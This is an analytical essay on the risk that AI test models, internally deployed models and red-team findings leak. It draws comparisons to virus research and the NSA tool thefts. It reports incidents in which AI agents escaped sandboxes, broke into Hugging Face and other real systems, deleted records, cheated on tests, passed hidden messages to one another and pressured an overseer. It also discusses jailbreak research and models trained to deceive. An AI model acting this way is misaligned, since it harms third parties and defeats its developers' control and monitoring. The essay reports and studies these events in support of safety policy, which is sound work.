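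A leak of most model organisms would also add less than an escape of the altered H5N1 viruses, which had no natural equivalent. Most model organisms are public models, or models weaker than public ones, that researchers have trained to misbehave. If a small model that insults people gets out, anyone who downloads it gains less than they would from an ordinary open-weight model. Because the full harm H is close to zero, the expected harm is too, even if escape is certain.

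The comparison with viruses works well in one respect, the risk from publishing methods. The US advisory board worried more about the published method than about the physical samples, because a competent laboratory with ordinary H5N1 could have repeated the work. Similarly, anyone can already get a public model, so a detailed method for fine-tuning it and the right training data can be nearly as useful as the finished model.

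### What OpenAI measured with gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually tested how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this was not enough because an attacker can change the model, so they altered the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

For biology, they let gpt-oss practice with a web browser on questions about laboratory work. In early experiments, it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and rewarded gpt-oss for finding them. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

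The researchers compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Their main closed model for comparison was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of capability in both areas. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse.

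| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten knowledge of biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
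| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, no hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The extra training helped a lot in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it learned to use the browser. It did little for hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and the browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a good approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could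 not.

OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology material in the model's original training data, but this made little difference. The company's o4-mini, which had no such reduction, did about as well in biology once both models had been trained in the same way not to refuse requests.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without advancing the frontier. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model in August 2025.

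The comparison with open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the other models did not get the same harmful training. But the study may have underestimated the worst case, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and a determined attacker could have put the missing biology texts back through further general training. The researchers also warned that small increases in risk could add up over successive releases. The reassuring hacking results apply to models from 2025, and open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro have since completed attacks on simulated networks.

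### Why certainty was correct for gpt-oss

OpenAI intended to publish the weights of the ordinary gpt-oss, so the chance that this model would get out was 100%. Outsiders could then train it for harm, so it was right to count whatever OpenAI's altered copy could do as a consequence of the release. This does not mean that the altered copy itself was certain to get out, or that its abilities should count as a harm of running the test. OpenAI could still have cancelled the release if the results had been bad.

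Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing the model has a 5% chance of doing $1 billion more harm than good, and that the test would reveal this in time. The test would then prevent $50 million of harm on average. An altered copy that exists for two weeks at a leak rate of 0.1 a year has a 0.4% chance of escaping. Even if every escape did $1 billion of harm, the expected harm would be only about $4 million. The critic who treats the copy's escape as certain would count the full $1 billion against the test and cancel it, and OpenAI would then have to decide on the release without knowing what attackers could do with the model.

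### What researchers keep and what they publish

OpenAI kept the altered weights private and published only a general outline of the training. Wallace and colleagues thought the value of openness about the process outweighed the little help the outline would give an attacker. If the altered weights had leaked, whoever obtained them would have saved the money, data and expertise needed to repeat the work. That is a much smaller harm than releasing an ability nobody else could obtain, but it would matter most for small groups that could run the model but not train it.

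Researchers who study misbehavior in weaker models often publish everything. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained small open-weight models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as harmful medical tips, and found that the models became hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects. They released the models and the data so other groups could study the effect. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers released 56 models with hidden bad behaviors, such as secret political loyalties, so others could test methods for uncovering them. Both groups altered models that the public already had, adding habits of little use to a criminal. Keeping the altered models private would have prevented very little harm and excluded most of the people who could learn from them.

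A small test model gets out more easily than a large one, and more people can run it because it fits on a laptop. Some fine-tuning changes so little that researchers can save the changes in a separate file, called an adapter, which may be thousands of times smaller than the model and is easy to smuggle out. A stolen adapter is useless without the original model, but if that model is public, anyone can use the adapter to make it dangerous.

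How long a developer keeps the model matters just as much. At the same leak rate of 0.1 a year, a copy kept for two years instead of two weeks has an 18% chance of getting out. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to keep a copy, such as checking a surprising result. They can often keep the training data and method instead and rebuild the model if they need it, although a thief who already has the original model could use the data and method too.

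| Test model | What an escape would add | Reasonable handling |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or public model with a harmless bad habit | Almost nothing | Publish the model and the method |
| Public model trained for a dangerous skill | Saves others the cost of the training | Keep the weights and detailed method private, and delete the copy after testing |
| Private model, stronger than any public one, with its refusals removed | The ability itself, until others catch up | Give few people access and delete the copy quickly |
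| Strong model trained to deceive or resist control | The same ability, and possibly harm that the model does on its own | Also cut it off from outside networks |

Only the models in the last two rows resemble the altered viruses. For these models, researchers should also apply Lipsitch and Galvani's condition and ask whether they could answer the same question with a weaker model. They often could if they want to know whether a detection method works at all, but not if they want to know what one particular model could do if someone misused it.

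Deleting a test model does not remove the code and examples that researchers have published from it. The person who started the forum discussion of AI gain-of-function research pointed out that code posted on GitHub may become training data for later models. Published examples of a model deceiving its overseers could reach future models in the same way, even if nobody leaks the weights. Researchers can reduce this risk by putting such material behind a login or in an encrypted archive, which other researchers can open but web crawlers usually cannot.

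## Unreleased models used inside companies

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before a public release or without one. Researchers can delete most test models within weeks, but a company that relies on a model for its own work may run it for months. Even if the weights never leave the company's servers, the model can do harm outside the company because it writes software, produces training data and sometimes accesses other people's computers.

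Anthropic disclosed one of these models, which it called Model 2, in the risk report it published on 14 August 2026. Its staff used the model "heavily" for coding, producing data and long autonomous tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios it was one of many exploratory versions that the company trains but never intends to release. thezvi thought there might be less routine reasons for holding it back, such as a worry that a release would speed up other developers.

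Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of these problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff completely would score about 85%.

An unreleased model could cause harm without leaking. Claude models already write a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's production systems, according to The Next Web, so a flaw that an internal model introduces could reach customers in an ordinary update. Anthropic's report lists eight ways a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could contribute to a catastrophe. Only one involves the model copying itself out and continuing to run elsewhere. Five others can happen entirely inside the company, for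 example if the model hides weaknesses in code or corrupts the data that will train its successors. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, also concerns a model that misuses its access inside an organisation.

### How many people can use an internal model

The number of people with access to an unreleased model varies widely. OpenAI says only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used the research model that later attacked Hugging Face. At Anthropic, traffic from roughly 50,000 contractors bypassed the biological-weapons filters for eleven months. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than just rate a fixed set of answers. Many of the vendors that vetted them had no screening that would stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for.

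Suppose one contractor in 10,000 had bad intentions. A group of 50,000 would then include five such people on average, and the chance of it including none would be e^(−5), or less than 1%. With that many people, it is sensible to assume that somebody will try to misuse the model, though the contractors could only query it and not copy its weights.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the risk in the real world, partly because most of the conversations were short. In its previous risk report, in February, it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. thezvi was troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect, and that concern seems right. A model without its filters can reach 50,000 people without being stolen if the company counts those people as internal users.

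### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block hacking in its products, to find out the most the models could do. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no route to the open internet.

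The agents (copies of OpenAI's models, each working on its own task) reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service while looking for the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating but believed that the grading program would require more. It didn't, so the break-in didn't raise their scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains.

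The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also used accounts on four other services. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. That matters because a great many people download software and models from Hugging Face.

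An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI attributes its behavior to training that had sometimes rewarded it for cheating and for probing the computers around it. Agents had also learned to leave messages for one another in places where they were not supposed to communicate.

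Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed earlier chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the ExploitGym test itself, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated, and published a 91-page analysis the same day as OpenAI's report.

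### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases, the earliest from April. In September the company disclosed a fourth, from January. All four happened in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional organisation's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises.

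| Model | What it reached | Damage | What it did on signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | No worse than the other cases, on a preliminary assessment | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that shared a name with the fictional one | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real and continued |
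| Mythos 5 | PyPI, the public registry of Python software | Its malicious package ran on 15 systems and gave it access to a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's web application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Broke into the application | Stopped |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the four models involved was a research model that the company did not intend to release. The other three were versions of models that customers could already use or would later get. Such incidents can involve released models as well as unreleased ones, since developers test both.

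In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mostly on the faulty setup and said the models had believed they were attacking a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reran the case in which the research model had stopped, and in most of the reruns the model continued the attack. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning as well as to the open connection. It found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

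Other developers and testers had similar incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models got into real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

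Victims often didn't notice these incidents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems before OpenAI had connected it to the test, but the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the April incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's announcement. The January incident wasn't discovered until August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

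### Actions escaped, but no report says that weights did

OpenAI and Anthropic describe models that acted on outside systems while their weights stayed in place. Anthropic explicitly says that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of the first three cases. OpenAI reports that its agents took credentials, code and data from Hugging Face, but doesn't mention OpenAI weights. That omission is a little less reassuring than an explicit denial, because the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

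A developer has more options when a model is still on its own servers. OpenAI stopped the tests within about a day of the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked the weights away, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model responsible. Meta could not do this once LLaMA was on the open internet. But on 29 July, six days after OpenAI had reported that all the models in the family were shut down, it found another saved version on its servers. Barnett's doubt about whether anyone can account for every copy of a model therefore applies inside a cooperative company too.

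Stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. Opus 4.7 deleted records. Agents put some of Hugging Face's private data into public datasets, where other people could have saved it. In a separate test on 19 July, a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. So after an incident, the developer also has to find whatever the model left on the victim's systems and on its own.

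A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would combine the two kinds of escape. Anthropic argues that this risk is low largely because it expects to detect and contain such an attempt. thezvi was not persuaded that the company could reliably stop future models from getting out, and pointed out that it had failed to notice its test models' internet access until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, but not evidence that any model has copied itself out.

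### What the incidents imply for the escape premise

By the definition used so far, these were escapes, since the models' effects left the developer's control. They therefore support a forecast that something will get out when developers test strong hacking models on a large scale. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. A single run was very unlikely to cause trouble, but at that rate the chance of getting through all of them without a break-in would be e^(−6), about 0.25%. (Four of the six runs attacked the same company. If the right count is three separate accidents, the chance is still only 5%.)

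That rate doesn't carry over to everyday use, because the developers had told these models to hack and had removed the usual safeguards. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's ordinary products. Accidents also happen in routine work. thezvi recounts a case from Anthropic's report in which an employee's unmonitored agent started other agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and staff noticed only because it deleted other people's jobs. Nothing left the company in that case.

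The incidents give much less support to the other half of the premise, that the full harm of a public release should be counted. OpenAI's research model attacked Hugging Face for a few days to achieve one narrow goal. If OpenAI had published the same model, anyone with enough hardware could have used it against any target for as long as they liked.

A leaked model does less harm if other companies would soon have built one as good, but this doesn't reduce the harm from what a model does itself. The attack on Hugging Face would have done the same damage if five other companies had owned models just as good. However, a model can act only while somebody runs it, so OpenAI ended the risk of further attacks by the research model when it encrypted the model and put it in storage, though the model could still be stolen.

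The estimate therefore needs a separate term for the cost of such actions, equal to the number of runs times the chance of a break-in per run times the average harm. For the hypothetical test model worth $100 million, the expected cost of theft by a state and escape to the public was $29 million. Suppose the company also runs the model 141,006 times, with break-ins at Anthropic's rate, and each break-in costs everyone involved a combined $2 million. Six break-ins would add $12 million, for a total of $41 million, so the model would still be worth making. Better isolation that prevented nine in ten break-ins would be worth buying at any price below $10.8 million.

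The case for using the premise as a design rule grew stronger in 2026. OpenAI has redesigned its research systems to allow for any single program, service or machine being compromised, which applies "assume breach" to the company's own models. thezvi wants developers to assume that an AI can get out of its sandbox, and to stop treating each escape as the result of one mistake. The rule is especially useful for tests of a model's maximum ability. Both companies say that their normal safeguards would have caught or blocked most of the behavior, but a developer can't measure maximum ability with those safeguards on. It has to rely on the test environment's containment, and should expect the model to find weak points in it.

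### Rules for models that stay inside

Many rules take effect only when a company releases a model. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release. A model like Model 2, which the company does not plan to release, would never come up for such a review.

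California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of those assessments.

Companies have begun to review models before their own staff use them. Anthropic did so for Model 2, and at first allowed its use only in places with better controls. thezvi welcomed this but noted that the review was much shorter than the one before a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among senior people, and relied largely on tests of earlier versions. A model that is only ever used internally gets no fuller review unless the company chooses to do one. Outsiders have also begun to assess the risk from misaligned agents inside companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February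 to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

None of these measures depends on the premise that dangerous models will get out. Even if a leak were impossible, a model used inside a company could sabotage the code it writes, mislead the researchers who rely on it or attack another company, so a review before internal use would still make sense.

Reporting is the weaker part of SB 53. Developers must tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the Hugging Face attack did not count as one. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Required reports go to the state, not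 the public. Nobody can therefore say how often models have broken out at companies that chose not to mention it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the attack the first very big example of an AI model breaking out and harming a third party. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still considers it strong but said the work was not done.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two representatives introduced in Congress on 23 July, has the same gap. It names the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty applies only to events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

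Some exemption makes sense because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm officials with reports and discourage testing. But the attack on Hugging Face and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, so these exemptions remove the duty to report in the setting where the known harm occurred. A narrower exemption could cover whatever a model does inside the test environment and end once the model gets into someone else's system.

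## Red-team findings and attack tools

Even a test that never touches an outside system produces a record of what worked, and that record can get out. Such findings are harder to keep secret than weights, since testers can remember them. A company can sell access to a model while keeping its weights secret, but findings are of little use until somebody shares them, because the people who find a flaw are seldom the people who can repair it.

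The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that the spread, or possible spread, of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Computer security has the longest record of such information getting out, because its specialists have written working attacks for decades.

### Two thefts of hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to sell hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It found few buyers, and on 14 April 2017 it published a large part of the collection for free. The most damaging tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years, and that the agency told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued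 a fix on 14 March, a month before the tool became public.

Many organisations did not install the fix. On 12 May a self-spreading program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to infect roughly 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. On 27 June a second program, NotPetya, entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data at companies around the world, causing damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

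Some of that damage would have happened without the leak, so it doesn't count as marginal harm. NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread to computers that had the fix. But the leak gave two governments a reliable attack that they had apparently not built for themselves.

The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first to get the tools, either. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some of them since March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. A spy agency can therefore expose its tools by using them, a risk that doesn't apply to findings kept for testing.

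The second theft was from FireEye, an American security company, which announced on 8 December 2020 that hackers working for a state had taken the tools its red team used to test customers' defenses. The same day, it published more than 300 rules for detecting the tools and a list of 16 flaws that customers should fix first. FireEye had seen no sign that anyone had used the stolen tools, and nobody has publicly traced a major attack to them since.

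These two cases aren't enough to show whether FireEye's openness led to the better outcome, because they also differed in other important ways. FireEye's tools contained no zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The thief also kept FireEye's tools private, while the Shadow Brokers released theirs publicly.

The cases show that a developer can still do something useful after a finding is stolen. FireEye made its stolen tools easier to detect, and the NSA's warning gave Microsoft time to write a fix. How much this helps depends on how quickly people act on the warning. The Windows fix had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, and for 105 days when NotPetya did.

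If the NSA had assumed from the start that EternalBlue would get out, it could have reported the underlying flaw years earlier and given up the intelligence the tool collected. Whether that would have been wise depends partly on how likely others were to find the same flaw.

### How often others find the same flaw

The best-known estimate comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which studied more than 200 zero-days that a private research group had collected. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. The flaws survived for 6.9 years on average, but SiliconANGLE (2017) reports that a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

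These figures do not fit a single constant rate, since 5.7% a year would imply an average life of about 17 years. Flaws also disappear when a company rewrites its code for unrelated reasons, which may explain part of the gap.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives another reason for caution, which is that the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy mostly worry about rival spies who find the same flaws and say nothing. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown of Exodus, which sells zero-days, also disagreed with the study about how long they last, saying that the average was closer to one year, with a maximum of three.

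Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rediscovery rates in records of flaws reported to software makers. They first published a rate that rose over eight years to 19.6% in 2016, and suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. The revised *Taking Stock* gives an overall rate of 12.7%, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android.

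The revised rate is still about twice RAND's. Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of flaws each rate covers. People who report flaws for a reward tend to search the same popular programs with similar methods, so they often find the same flaws. A group building a private stockpile has reason to prefer flaws that others will miss. Neither rate is therefore a good guide to secret flaws in general.

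The rate matters because it determines what a leak changes. Let ρ be the yearly rate at which others find a flaw independently, and λ the rate at which the secret leaks. In any short period, the odds of a leak against a rediscovery are λ to ρ, so the chance that the leak comes first is

λ/(λ + ρ).

A 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year corresponds to ρ = −ln(1 − 0.057), or about 0.059. The average wait for a rediscovery is 1/ρ, so if the flaw leaks, others learn of it earlier by that amount on average. The table uses an invented leak rate of 0.1 a year and assumes that nobody repairs the flaw. It also treats all the published figures as yearly rates, which is only roughly right for those from Herr and colleagues.

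| Chance that others find the flaw within a year | Chance that it is still secret from them after three years, without a leak | Average wait for others to find it | Chance that a leak comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 84% | 17 years | 63% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all software) | 67% | 7.4 years | 42% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 48% | 4 years | 29% |
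| 50% (invented) | 12.5% | 1.4 years | 13% |

A low rate of rediscovery makes secrecy more valuable, because silence keeps a flaw from others for longer, but it also makes a leak more harmful for the same reason. Anyone who defends a stockpile by saying that others rarely find the same flaws must therefore accept that its theft would do a great deal of harm. For example, the NSA seems to have used the EternalBlue flaw for five years without anyone else reporting it to Microsoft, and its leak did serious damage.

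When others often rediscover the same flaws, leaking them matters less, and so does keeping them secret. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is as common as his group found, governments should keep fewer flaws secret or examine each decision to keep one secret more aggressively.

### How AI changes the rate

The 2017 estimates date from a time when people did most of the searching. AI has probably raised the rate of rediscovery since then, as a simple model suggests. Suppose two teams search the same program independently and every flaw is equally hard to find. If the second team finds 5% of all the flaws, it should also find about 5% of those on the first team's list, and if it finds 50% of all the flaws, it should find about half the list. In practice the overlap is higher, because some flaws are easier to find and both teams find those.

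The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this but indirect. Well-known organisations recorded a far larger number of serious vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, which suggests that searchers now find a larger share of the vulnerabilities that exist. AISLE's claim that small open models could recognize some of the flaws Anthropic showcased is weaker evidence, since recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

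None of this measures how often two groups find the same secret flaw. A count of duplicate reports to large software makers, before and after the spring of 2026, would be much better evidence.

If only the strongest model can find a flaw, how soon others find it depends on when they get an equally strong model. For hacking, that has mostly taken four to seven months. A developer that finds such a flaw should report it quickly, since it can't expect to be the only one who knows about it for the 17 years that RAND's rate implies.

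### What AI researchers withhold

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known AI finding of this kind. A small American company had a model that proposed new drugs and was normally set to avoid toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, the researchers made it look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

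The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and they left the new ones out of their article. They published the idea because they wanted other chemists to realize what their tools could do. They said they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to create them again.

The escape premise is partly right in this case. The idea was always likely to spread, since similar software and data were public and other chemists could have thought of it. The same was not true of the list of chemicals, and withholding it lost almost nothing because readers did not need it to understand the warning. A leak of the list would probably have added little danger as well, because the toxicities were only predictions and an attacker would still have had to make the chemicals. Known weapons would also have had to be made, but their toxicity was less uncertain. Counting the experiment's harm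 as 40,000 potential weapons would therefore greatly overstate it.

Researchers who attack language models have often published more. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues described an automatic way to find text that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Some of the attacks they developed on open models also worked on commercial ones. They told the companies first, then published the method and code. They made the familiar argument that any dedicated team could have discovered the method, so publishing it would add little harm.

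Publishing a finding does little good unless defenders can use it. A software maker can usually remove a particular flaw. AI companies, by contrast, could block the specific attack texts that Zou and colleagues had found, but the method could generate more. A finding about a language model may therefore stay dangerous longer after disclosure than an ordinary software flaw, which is a reason to give developers more time before publishing.

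Developers also withhold parts of their own safety documents. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, redacts caveats on six of ten security controls. Developers have good reason to do this, because a list of weaknesses in their defenses would help a thief. But outsiders then can't tell a minor caveat from one that undermines the control.

A rule in California's SB 53 is meant to limit this problem. Developers can redact required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, which preserves evidence for a later investigation but doesn't let the public check a redaction now.

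By Kerckhoffs' rule, a company should expect an attacker to learn the redacted caveats eventually, perhaps from a former employee. Redacting them is then useful mainly because it gives the company time to fix the weakness.

Test questions raise a similar problem. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) measures knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Li, Pan and colleagues wanted to publish it, so they chose questions closely related to the dangerous knowledge and removed the most sensitive ones. The result is safer to share but measures the danger less directly. Other evaluators keep their tests private, often just to stop developers from training on the questions. If such a test leaks, the main harm may be that it no longer measures anything, which is much less serious than a weapon reaching the public.

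### The encryption warning of December 2026

A much more serious finding became partly public on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say in the statement whether both companies had found the same weaknesses. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before anyone built the models. Both companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

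These discoveries prompted the US government's warning three days earlier, when the NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. These methods are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the mathematics behind them does not share the weaknesses. In a second statement, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. They also wanted the country's infrastructure to be ready for the "inevitable widespread use" of advanced AI, including by criminals and hostile states.

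The word "inevitable" is unusually strong, but it refers to AI capabilities in general. Neither government statement predicts that these particular findings will leak. The advice to replace the old encryption before an adversary can break it, however the adversary might learn how, is an example of the design rule.

Anthropic handled another discovery very differently in the same weeks. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company had first shared the results with the government and a group of outside cryptographers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the group soon noted that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Experts could check the published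 result and explain why it was not an emergency.

They could not do this for the withheld findings. Johnson (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that officials named no affected algorithms, and that rumors spread that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Soghoian (2026) worries in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that frightened organizations will rush to replace their encryption, which costs more than a planned change and can take important systems offline. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Both may be right, since a short delay lets experts assess a finding, but a warning without details leaves everyone else guessing until the details are released.

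A warning about a secret finding can also begin to spread the finding before anyone leaks it. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, and Soghoian describes how one engineer used that list to infer what the secret discovery might be. The NSA did not say in the guidance that anyone had broken those methods, so the inference may be wrong. But rivals can learn where to look from advice that is specific enough for defenders to follow, and they have more reason to keep searching once they know that a weakness exists.

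Officials may have wanted more than secrecy. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research. She supports being careful about what to disclose, but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the two AI companies make the same argument.

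The fear of theft and Goldwasser's argument both assume that adversaries will learn of the weaknesses, but they support opposite policies. If adversaries would learn of them mainly through theft, not doing the research leaves nothing to steal. If they would discover the weaknesses themselves, pausing the research mostly delays the warning to defenders. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which is some evidence for the second view, but they have similar models, and American rivals may be much closer to each other than to foreign ones.

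A secret also has to be kept unusually long here because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already storing encrypted data. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer methods in the first half of 2027, but this will protect only what they send afterwards. A message recorded in 2026 that must stay confidential until 2036 remains exposed for the whole ten years. If adversaries acquire a way to read it, by theft or their own work, at a rate of 0.1 per year, the chance that they do so by 2036 is 63%. "It will get out eventually" is therefore a much better guide for recorded messages like these than for a test model that a company deletes after two weeks.

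## Safeguards meant to survive a leak
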